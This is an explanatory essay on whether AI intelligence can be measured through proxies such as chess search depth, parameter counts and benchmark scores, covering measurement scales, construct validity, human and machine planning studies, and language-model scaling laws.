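# Measuring General Intelligence in AI from Search Depth, Parameter Counts and Benchmark Scores

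## What would it take to measure intelligence by a proxy?

Nobody observes intelligence directly, in a person or in a machine. Psychologists infer it from answers to test questions. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) infer it from whatever they can count, such as how many moves ahead a chess program searches, how many adjustable numbers a neural network contains, or how many questions in a set a model gets right. Each of these numbers is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one they want to know. Some proxies are quite good, but the arithmetic that people do with them still may not be valid.

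In February 2018, Ian Pearson, a futurist at the UK firm Futurizon, told a panel in Dubai that AI could be "billions of times smarter than humans", as Kharpal reported in *AI will be ‘billions of times’ smarter than humans*. As a remedy, Pearson proposed linking people's brains to the computer so that they would have "the same IQ" as it. Whether or not he is right about the future, what number, on what scale, would make his claim true?

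IQ wouldn't work as the measure of intelligence, because it is based on rank. Test makers in effect take a person's rank in the population and convert it to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. On a bell curve, the top scorer among eight billion people would get about 195, and beyond that there are no ranks left to convert. The scale's zero is also arbitrary, so the percentage difference between two scores depends on the scale chosen. Someone with an IQ of 150 looks 50% smarter than someone with 100, but on a scale with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 833 and 500, a difference of 67%.

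There is a version of the billion that somebody did derive. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil dated the "Singularity", his name for the point at which unaided humans can no longer follow technical progress, to 2045, and predicted that the machine intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". The steps appear in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his book. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys that much computing. The world spends around $10¹² a year on computation, so a year's spending buys

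(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ computations per second,

which is a billion times 10²⁶. The billion is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion-dollar budget. It is a perfectly respectable quantity, and its unit is computations per second. Getting from there to "a billion times as intelligent" takes a further premise, that intelligence is proportional to computing capacity, and nothing in the sum supports that premise.

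Claims of this form are still common. Elon Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that "AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", according to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026). Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, expects AI to become a thousand times smarter than people, however one defines it, in an interview that Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈* reproduces in Chinese. But the multiple depends on the definition. A thousand may be far too low if intelligence is measured in computations per second. If it is measured by the share of chess games won against the world champion, no machine can be a thousand times better than a player who already wins more than one game in a thousand, because the share can't exceed 100%.

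### From the reading to the thing that matters

A clinical thermometer is an example of successful measurement by proxy. A parent reads the length of a column of liquid, infers the child's temperature from it, and then infers how ill the child is. The relationship between length and temperature is close to a law of physics, and the maker of the thermometer has checked it. Temperature is only loosely related to illness. A child at 40 °C is probably more ill than a child at 38 °C, but nobody would try to say how many times more, and some very ill children have no fever.

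Every measurement of intelligence takes two steps, first from the reading to what was measured, and then from what was measured to what people care about. Suppose Anna scores 6 on a ten-question maths test and Ben scores 4. Is Anna better at maths?

The marks are an unreliable guide even to skill at questions like these, because ten questions is a small sample. If both pupils had an even chance of getting each question right, their marks would still differ by two or more about half the time. A longer test fixes this, but it doesn't show that skill at these questions reflects ability in maths, which might include proving things or noticing that a practical problem is a maths problem. Still, if the test is reasonably sensible and Anna keeps beating Ben on longer versions of it, she is probably better at maths.

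"Anna is 50% better at maths" is a different kind of claim, and the marks don't support it, because the size of the gap depends on the choice of questions and arithmetic, even when nothing about either pupil changes. If the test included ten more easy questions that both pupils got right, the marks would be 16 and 14, and Anna's lead would be 14%. If we instead compared the odds of a right answer on the original ten questions, they would be 6 to 4 for Anna and 4 to 6 for Ben, making her odds 2.25 times his.

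AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) have the same structure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a metric, a task and a phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the metric is how often a model's answer exactly matches the correct one, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A model's percentage on GSM8K is the reading, and its skill at grade-school word problems is the thing read, but most people who quote the percentage are interested in the reasoning.

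### Constructs, and the evidence that a test measures one

Psychologists call an attribute a construct if nobody can observe it directly and it has to be inferred from measurements, as with intelligence or mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalised the idea in 1955, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to AI, with a model's supposed capabilities as the constructs.

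No one can compare a test score with the construct itself, so the evidence for validity is always indirect, and it comes in several kinds.

Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover everything important in the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The competition forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on all of them and still make mistakes with large numbers, so the benchmark leaves out a part of mathematics that its name seems to include.

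For convergent validity, a test's scores should rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same construct. If two benchmarks are both meant to measure programming ability but rank the same twenty models quite differently, at least one of them is measuring something else.

Discriminant validity is the reverse check, that scores should not correlate too closely with tests of a different construct. Suppose a reasoning benchmark accepts answers only in JSON, a strict data format. If its scores correlate as closely with a pure formatting test as with other reasoning tests, the benchmark partly measures formatting. This check is especially hard to apply to general intelligence, because a general ability should affect performance on nearly every test, so it is hard to name tests that should be unrelated to it.

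Criterion validity is how closely a score relates to an outcome outside the test. It is called predictive validity when the outcome comes later. For example, a coding benchmark would have predictive validity if models with higher scores went on to write more of the code that professional programmers accept into their projects. For most practical purposes, evidence of criterion validity is the first to ask for.

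Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and about a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, even though two marks in ten can easily arise by luck. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because agreement on a sample of 46 articles that two people reviewed was only 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even on a generous reading, much of the reason to believe that many of these benchmarks measure what they claim is their names.

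Even if everyone supplied such evidence, it would show very little about amounts, because convergent, discriminant and criterion validity all rest on correlations. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 10 correlate at 0.97 with their squares. A test could distort the construct as badly as squaring does, greatly exaggerating the top of the scale, and still pass every check above.

### Which sums the numbers allow

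What one may do with a number depends on its scale, and temperature has had all the relevant kinds.

Sorting bowls of water by touch into cold, warm and hot gives an ordinal scale, which records their order but not how far apart they are in temperature. The labels 1, 2 and 50 would work as well as 1, 2 and 3, because any relabelling that keeps the order keeps all the information.

Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same rise as going from 20 °C to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit both are rises of 18 degrees. Readings on an interval scale can be converted by any formula ax + b with a positive, which can change the size of the unit and move the zero. Because the zero can move, ratios between readings mean nothing. Water at 20 °C is not twice as hot as water at 10 °C, since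 the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is not twice 50.

The kelvin scale is a ratio scale. Its zero is the lowest possible temperature, and the only permitted relabelling is multiplication by a positive constant. It therefore makes sense to say that one temperature is twice another, and water at 20 °C (293 K) is about 3.5% hotter than water at 10 °C (283 K).

Different claims about AI require different scales of measurement. "This model is more intelligent than that one" requires only an ordinal scale. "AI is improving faster than it did last year" requires an interval scale because it compares two gaps. "Twice as intelligent" and "billions of times smarter" both require a ratio scale.

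*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticises the habit of plotting benchmark scores against time and looking for speed-ups and turning points. Suppose the best model scores 80% one year, 90% the next and 96% the year after. Progress is slowing if we measure it in percentage points, since the gains are 10 and then 6. But the odds of a correct answer rise from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1 and then 24 to 1, and on that scale progress is speeding up, with gains of 5 and then 15. Both scales put the three models in the same order, so if the benchmark establishes only their order, nothing in the data determines which scale is right.

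Musk's "sum of human intelligence" requires even more than a ratio scale, because the quantity must also add up across people. Temperature in kelvin has a true zero, but pouring together two cups of water at 300 K gives water at 300 K, not 600 K. Kurzweil could total computations per second because they do add up across brains and machines. It is an open question whether intelligence can be added like length or, like temperature, cannot, and a million people of average ability at physics do not obviously amount to one Einstein.

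### Three proxies and three questions

Three proxies come up again and again in arguments about how intelligent machines are.

Lookahead depth is how many steps ahead a system examines before it acts. Chess programmers count it in plies, where a ply is a single move by one side. Each extra ply multiplies the number of possible continuations, so *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) describes the computing power needed to look further ahead as growing exponentially.

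Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and large language models have billions of them. The parameter count describes how a system is built, and its developer knows it before the system has done anything.

Benchmark scores measure how well a system performs on a set of tasks. Researchers also combine scores from many benchmarks into a single figure for each model, which is the closest thing AI has to an IQ.

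We can ask whether search depth, parameter counts and benchmark scores each rank systems correctly, measure how much intelligence a system has, and track a single real attribute. People tend to confuse these three questions and treat a good answer to one as an answer to the others.

The least demanding requirement is that a proxy rank systems correctly, which it can do without measuring how much better one is than another. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), which disputes Pearson's figure of billions, gives the example of a player who beats another in every game. The results show who is better, but not whether the winner is twice, a hundred times or a million times as good.

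Parameters are easy to count, and the counts form a ratio scale with a true zero, so a network with 200 billion parameters has exactly twice as many as one with 100 billion. That precision carries over to intelligence only if the relation between parameter count and intelligence is equally precise. Kurzweil's billion has the same weakness, as does any argument that treats its conclusion as exact because it counts some component exactly.

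Whether the numbers reflect a single attribute is a further question. A decathlon total ranks athletes well and would probably predict next year's placings. But one cannot tell from the totals alone whether they reflect a general athleticism that drives performance in all ten events or ten partly separate skills that a points table adds together. An overall score for AI models raises the same problem, even if statisticians find a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in the scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that professional standards in educational and psychological testing call for evidence about a test's internal structure before anyone reads a single total as a summary of ability.

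How many of these conditions must hold depends on the claim. A company choosing between two models for its own work needs only a correct ranking of them on similar tasks. Pearson's claim requires a single attribute that humans and machines share, a unit for measuring it, and a zero point.

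## Does looking further ahead make a system more intelligent?

Lookahead depth is more likely than parameter counts or benchmark scores to be part of intelligence rather than just a sign of it. Planning involves working out what would happen if one took different actions, and a system that can follow the consequences for ten steps will find things that a system limited to two steps can't. A given chess program generally plays better when it searches deeper. But depth is a poor way to compare different systems, and it is often unclear how to measure it in people and neural networks.

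### Why depth grows so slowly

A chess program chooses a move by building a tree. The root is the current position, and each branch is a legal move leading to a new position with branches of its own. At some depth the program stops and applies an evaluation function, a rule of thumb that turns a position into a number, for example by adding up the values of the pieces. It then passes these numbers back up the tree, taking the best one available when it is to move and the worst one for itself when the opponent is to move, on the assumption that the opponent will choose that reply. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

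If every position has b legal moves, a search to a depth of d plies has to examine about bᵈ positions. Turned round, N positions buy a depth of

d = log N ÷ log b.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four plies ahead (two moves by each side) means examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions, and looking eight plies ahead means examining more than two trillion. A computer that examines a million times as many positions as its rival therefore looks log(1,000,000) ÷ log(35) ≈ 3.9 plies further ahead.

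Real programs do better than this because they skip most of the tree. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply it examines wins the program's queen, it can reject the second move at once, since the opponent needs only one good reply. Alpha-beta pruning, as this method is called, cuts the work to roughly the square root of bᵈ if the program always happens to examine the best moves first. Searching a million times more positions then adds about 8 plies instead of 4, though depth still grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions searched.

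### From chess to superintelligence

The computer scientist Curry Guinn built a general argument on this kind of arithmetic in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*. It goes roughly like this:

1. To be more intelligent is to be better at predicting the future, at anticipating how one's actions will change it, and at choosing the actions that lead to one's goals.
2. Much of the world is chaotic, or branches the way a chess game does. In such a world, exponential growth in knowledge and computing power extends prediction only linearly.
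3. So machines with vastly more computing power than a brain would be only modestly more intelligent than people.

Exponential growth in computing power is already a premise of the argument, so faster hardware doesn't refute it. But moving from the second step to the third requires an unstated premise, that intelligence grows in proportion to how far ahead one can predict.

The evidence about chaos comes from a simple equation in which each value is the square of the previous one minus 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the values run −1.65, 0.82, −1.22 and so on, and never settle into a repeating pattern. Guinn treats the value as an object's position in metres and asks how long a forecast stays good if the first measurement is off by one angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre. The forecast lasts 49 steps. Making the measurement a million times more precise extends that to 74 steps, only 1.5 times as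 far.

The reason is that errors multiply. If the true value is x and the forecaster has x + e, then one step later the two differ by (x + e)² − x², which is 2xe plus a negligible e², so each step multiplies the error by about 2x. That can shrink the error or nearly quadruple it, but the average factor implied by Guinn's two figures is about 1.74 per step, since a millionfold gain in precision added 25 steps and 1.74²⁵ is about a million. Guinn takes the Planck length, roughly 10²⁵ times smaller than an angstrom, as the limit of possible measurement. At the same rate, measuring that precisely should add 104 steps to the original 49, for 153 in total. Guinn reports 3.14 times the original horizon, or 154.

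For one instance of the three-body problem (three masses pulling on each other by gravity), the same gain in precision extended the horizon from 1,865 to 10,394 seconds. Guinn also cites weather researchers who put the limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data.

An experiment on branching used the chess engine Stockfish. The engine played itself 100 times, stopping each game after 20 moves, and then chose the next move under different limits on how many positions it could examine. These choices were compared with the best three moves from a search of 2³⁴ positions (about 17 billion), which took around four hours. Agreement rose steeply at first and then levelled off, and a search of 2²³ positions did as well as one of 2³⁰. Beyond about 2¹⁹ positions (half a million), each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time.

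### What is a modest edge worth?

The chess experiment took its reference answers from Stockfish, the same engine it was testing, with the same evaluation function. It therefore measured how soon Stockfish's answers match those from its own longer search. If the evaluation function misjudges some kind of position, a short search and a four-hour search may well make the same mistake, and the comparison will count that as agreement. A search that picked the third-best move would apparently also have passed. With 100 positions, a rate of 5% is five positions, with a standard error of about two.

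A more serious problem for the paper's argument is Guinn's concession, near the end, that a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. That is plausible, since a 40-move game offers 40 chances. Such a win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 to 150 points on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected result. If each doubling of the search gave this edge over the level below, ten doublings would add up to at least 700 points, and a player with a 700-point lead should score about 98%. Those ten doublings take a thousand times the work and add two to four plies of depth. The edge can't stay constant, because games between near-perfect players end in draws, but the calculation shows how a small gain in depth could decide nearly every game.

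Guinn knew that deeper search raises ratings. He reproduces Diogo Ferreira's 2013 estimates of Elo by search depth, but sets them aside because winning percentages are a poor way to compare vastly unequal players. He prefers to count how often deeper search changes the chosen move, and his results match those of Steenhuisen (2005), who studied searches to depths of up to 20. Extra search soon looks almost worthless by this measure, although the same changes look decisive when measured by the games they win.

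Machines are now far better than people at chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating on a list for computers as 3652 in April 2026, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. The gap of 770 points is rough because the ratings come from different pools of players, but nobody expects a human to win a match. The engine may still see only a few plies further, as Guinn could reply, but then being "modestly better" is compatible with winning all the time, and his conclusion is much less reassuring than it sounds. In his own example from finance, a machine that can predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading.

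The argument from chaos is stronger than the argument from chess, because intelligence can't make up for a measurement that nobody can take. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but points out that humans may be far from them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the EU by a given date. The best participants, the "superforecasters", were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. In Guinn's equation, tripling the horizon took 10²⁵ times more precision. The comparison is loose because world politics is a different sort of system, but the superforecasters achieved their results with human brains, some of them in a few hours a day. Sotala thinks they probably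 didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else.

This is good evidence that most people are well short of the limit of forecasting accuracy on questions up to about a year ahead, but much weaker evidence about longer horizons. Sotala himself cites an earlier study by Philip Tetlock in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, perhaps because the task is impossible.

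Using a forecast to measure intelligence is also odd when the definition includes acting. Guinn's equation doesn't allow anyone to observe the object again at step 40 or to push it. Someone steering a small boat through rough water can't predict the waves a minute from now, and she doesn't need to, because she keeps looking and correcting. A prediction horizon doesn't measure how quickly and how well she corrects, which is a large part of her skill.

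### How far ahead do good players look?

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players, but there was no clear difference in how deep they searched. They differed much more in what they took in at a glance, and after seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, grandmasters could put nearly all the pieces back from memory. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether expertise is mostly pattern recognition or mostly lookahead, and *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) still presents it as a debate.

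Some of the best recent evidence for lookahead comes from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They studied four-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses played on a 4-by-9 board. Nobody can observe how far ahead a person is thinking, so they built a computer model that searches a tree of moves, uses an evaluation function, and occasionally misses something on the board. They fitted the model to each player's moves as closely as possible and used its search depth as an estimate of the player's.

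Thirty people played over five sessions and improved by 90 Elo points on average (give or take 26). In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer lapses of attention for 46. The players' judgement of positions got very slightly worse. Practice made people plan deeper, but better attention contributed at least as much to their improvement.

In another experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues varied the time limit between 5 and 20 seconds per move. With more time, people planned deeper but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more, which cancelled out the benefit of planning deeper. If depth measured skill, the same people should have become more skilled whenever they had more time.

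Depths of 4 to 6 plies best fitted these players, which is more than people report when asked and more than earlier studies had found. This estimate calls for caution, partly because the model plans its later moves only loosely. A person's depth also varies with the problem, so people probably have no single lookahead depth. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles that required a minimum of anywhere from one to eight steps of planning. For each type of puzzle, people's initial plans looked most like those of a planner with exactly the minimum depth.

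People can also reason quite well with hardly any lookahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 238 people to judge from the rules alone how 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants, were likely to turn out. The result of perfect play, which could be worked out for 78 of the games, accounted for 62% of the variation in people's judgements of those games. A model that looks one step ahead and imagines about six quick games accounted for 81% of the variation across all 121 games, against 65% for a version that searches about five steps deep. Judging an unfamiliar game from its rules seems at least as good an example of general intelligence as mastering one game, and a measure of lookahead would capture almost none of it.

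### Strong chess without search

Neural networks show even more clearly that a system can play chess well without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. They then trained networks to reproduce these estimates, which numbered about 15 billion. Each network scores the legal moves and plays the one with the highest score, without exploring any replies. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

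They also held a tournament that included two engines built around neural networks, Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, each with and without tree search.

| System in the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues | Tree search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network alone | No | 1992 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 |
| Leela, value network alone | No | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | Yes, 400 simulations | 2470 |
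| Leela | Yes, 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 |

Search makes both engines much stronger, adding 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. But Leela's network without tree search comes within about 50 points of AlphaZero with tree search, even though ranking the systems by how much they search would put those two far apart.

The transformer still depended on search, but the search happened before the game instead of during it. The network learned from Stockfish, an engine that searches, and producing its training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time. The network also had a weakness in completely won positions, where many moves get the same top score. Because it has no plan to follow, it may switch aimlessly among these moves and fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish to choose among the top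 moves once victory seemed certain.

Guinn expected that neural networks might be proposed as a way around the limits of search, and argued in 2020 that they reach a ceiling that more data or processing time can't raise. Later chess results mostly contradict him. Increasing the transformer from 9 million to 136 million to 270 million parameters raised its tournament rating from 2025 to 2259 to 2299. When trained on only 10,000 games, the larger networks began to overfit, doing well on the training data at the expense of new positions, but training on 100,000 games prevented this. He was closer to right about adding layers, which stopped helping at about 16 when the number of parameters was held fixed. None of the networks matched Stockfish. Networks often level off when only one resource is increased, and Guinn seems to have mistaken that for a ceiling on networks in general. *Tracing the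 Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search, using only its move suggestions.

Deep search can also misjudge positions that a beginner can judge correctly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a fortress, a position in which one side has extra pieces but can't break through. White can keep moving his rooks and Black his king, and the game is a draw. Stockfish rates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule, which can be 100 plies away because the rule requires fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Even with ideal pruning, a full search to that depth would need to examine around 10⁷⁷ positions. A person notices that nothing White tries makes progress, so they don't need to check each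 continuation separately.

The evidence is anecdotal, and the failing isn't universal. The post reports that Leela does no better on these positions, but *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a fortress in which the network CF-240M finds the only drawing move. One commenter on the post explains that Stockfish's developers accept changes only if they perform well enough in games of the engine against itself, and fortresses are too rare in those games for a fix to improve the results enough. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess players in existence, can therefore keep a weakness that a casual player doesn't have.

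### Lookahead inside a network

"Searchless" is a slightly misleading name for these networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves in a single pass and that a weaker version can't. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the numbers for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the right move became. The effect was far larger for the square where the player's following move would land a piece, two plies after the current one, than for an ordinary square. On average, it was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. A simple readout trained on the internal numbers also identified that later move with 92%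 accuracy.

So a network that runs no search procedure has learned to do some lookahead, though how much is hard to determine. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes studies of this kind as bound to a particular task and horizon, so the reported depth partly reflects how far ahead the researchers tested.

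Lookahead also does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network favours after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the network favoured the correct move at some intermediate layer but finally chose another, usually quieter one. This happened even in many puzzles where the correct move led to checkmate in two. The signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles too. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

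### Planning depth in language models

Depth should be easy to measure in language models that write out their reasoning, because readers can see what the models considered, but it is also easy to measure badly. *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025), a study of a Vietnamese board game, defines planning depth as the number of steps a model generates per move, and reports a depth of more than 250 for one model on some moves. A model could score highly on this measure just by writing more, without looking further ahead.

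Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) were much more careful in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had 27 models play the same four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, another language model turned each text into a tree of the moves it mentioned. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 plies, compared with 4 to 6 for humans. The human figures come from a fitted model and the machine figures from text, so the exact gap may not mean much.

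More search helped GPT-OSS-120B, which built larger trees and won more games on a higher reasoning setting, with nothing else about the model changed. Across models, though, the benefit came from breadth, meaning the number of different first moves they considered. Once Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth, depth did not improve predictions of win rates.

They then edited the written reasoning of three models and had each one choose again. Deleting the conclusion and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When they restored only the passages about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed less than 5% of the time, and restoring the long lines of deeper lookahead as well made almost no difference. This is one game, and models from other domains might behave differently, but the result is a strong reason not to use a transcript to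 measure how far ahead a model searches.

Depth also depends on whether a model may write down its steps. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a set of paths leading out from a central point and asked for the first step towards a particular endpoint, which a model can find only by tracing the path. Without writing anything down, a tiny network with 1.6 million parameters learned to plan three steps, GPT-4o managed five after extra training on the task, and GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, reached seven from a few examples. Models trained to write out the steps handled twenty, the most tested. Without written steps, GPT-4o planned only two steps further than the tiny network, although GPT-4o can translate, write code and answer questions on almost any subject and the network can only trace paths.

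Stockfish, a chess engine, searches far deeper than any language model but can only play chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that, as of its writing, no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. Ranking systems by lookahead depth would therefore put Stockfish above every language model, which is correct for chess but clearly wrong as a measure of general intelligence.

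## What do parameter counts say about intelligence?

Parameter counts at least rank language models above chess programs. The transformer that reached grandmaster level without search has 270 million parameters, while GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion and can attempt almost any written task. For a few years, the count also predicted fairly well which of two language models would do better. It is a much worse predictor now, mainly because developers have found cheaper ways to improve a model than making it bigger.

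### What a parameter does

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called a bias, and passes the total on, often after replacing negative totals with zero. The weights and biases are the parameters. A tiny spam filter might compute

0.8 × (exclamation marks) − 1.5 × (earlier emails from the sender) + 0.2

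and flag the email if the answer is above zero. This filter has three parameters. To train it, a programmer shows it labelled emails and nudges the three numbers in whichever direction reduces its mistakes.

However long the training lasts, each exclamation mark will add the same amount to the spam score, whoever sent the email. A larger network, in which units feed into other units, can learn that exclamation marks are suspicious from strangers and harmless from friends, and can learn millions of similar exceptions. Extra parameters let a network store more patterns and facts, but training may not fill that capacity with anything useful.

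### Ten times more parameters

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The usual measure of their error is the loss, which is the average of −ln p across tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along a remarkably smooth curve. With plenty of data and long training, a network with N parameters had a loss of about

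L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076.

Increasing the parameter count tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, which is a 16% reduction. For example, going from 150 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.74 to 2.30 and raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from 6.4% to 10%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

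The number of parameters affected the loss much more than their arrangement did. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But the curve was this clean only because Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents the tokens in the vocabulary, out of the parameter count. One of their small networks, with two layers that are each 128 numbers wide, has about 0.4 million parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in the table.

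They also worked out how to spend a fixed budget of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a budget ten times larger, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Larger networks learned more from each token, so it seemed best to train a very large network and stop early. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this advice seems to contradict their own exponents, since ten times more data lowered the loss by 20%, while ten times more parameters lowered it by 16%.

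### How a smaller model won

Developers followed this advice, and by 2022 the largest models had hundreds of billions of parameters, but most were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) tested the advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data.

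The disagreement came partly from the training schedule. Training adjusts parameters in large steps at first and smaller ones later, on a schedule that assumes a certain amount of data. If the schedule assumes 130 billion tokens and researchers measure the loss after 20 billion, the steps are still large and the loss is higher than in a run planned for 20 billion. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, which made short training runs look less effective than they were. Most of their networks were also much smaller than those in the later study.

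Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and more than four times the data. The table compares these two models with GPT-3 and MT-NLG, the largest of the four, on sentences with an ambiguous gap to fill (Winogrande), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU).

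| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Winogrande | BoolQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 70.2% | 60.5% | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 70.1% | 79.3% | 60.0% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 73.0% | 78.2% | not given |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 74.9% | 83.7% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla, the smallest model, came first on all three tests. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a newer method for adjusting its parameters, which improved its results somewhat. Also, only two large models were trained on the same budget. But it is hard to trust parameter count as a measure of ability when a model with less than a seventh of MT-NLG's parameters beats it.

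To describe all their results together, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict another person's every word. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little data. When one of these terms is already small, reducing it further barely helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model as capacity-limited when it has too few parameters for its data and data-limited in the opposite case. Gopher was data-limited, so most of the benefit of its size went to waste.

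Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so minimising the loss on a fixed budget means balancing the two terms. The best N then grows as the budget to the power β ÷ (α + β), which is one half if α and β are equal. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave powers of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the earlier study. Changing the training schedule and the range of model sizes overturned the original advice. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local fits to data that may not hold everywhere, and this reversal is a good reason to do so.

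### What a lower loss is worth

Both laws predict the loss, which is an average over all the tokens in a text. Most of those tokens don't affect whether the reasoning is right. If a model gets one minus sign wrong in a page of algebra, the average hardly changes, but the answer is wrong.

Loss predicts test scores only loosely. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's loss was only 4% lower than Gopher's (1.97 against 2.05), but Chinchilla gave 19% fewer wrong answers on MMLU. It improved on 51 of the 57 subjects and got worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. From the two losses alone, one could have guessed that Chinchilla would do better overall, but not by how much or on which subjects.

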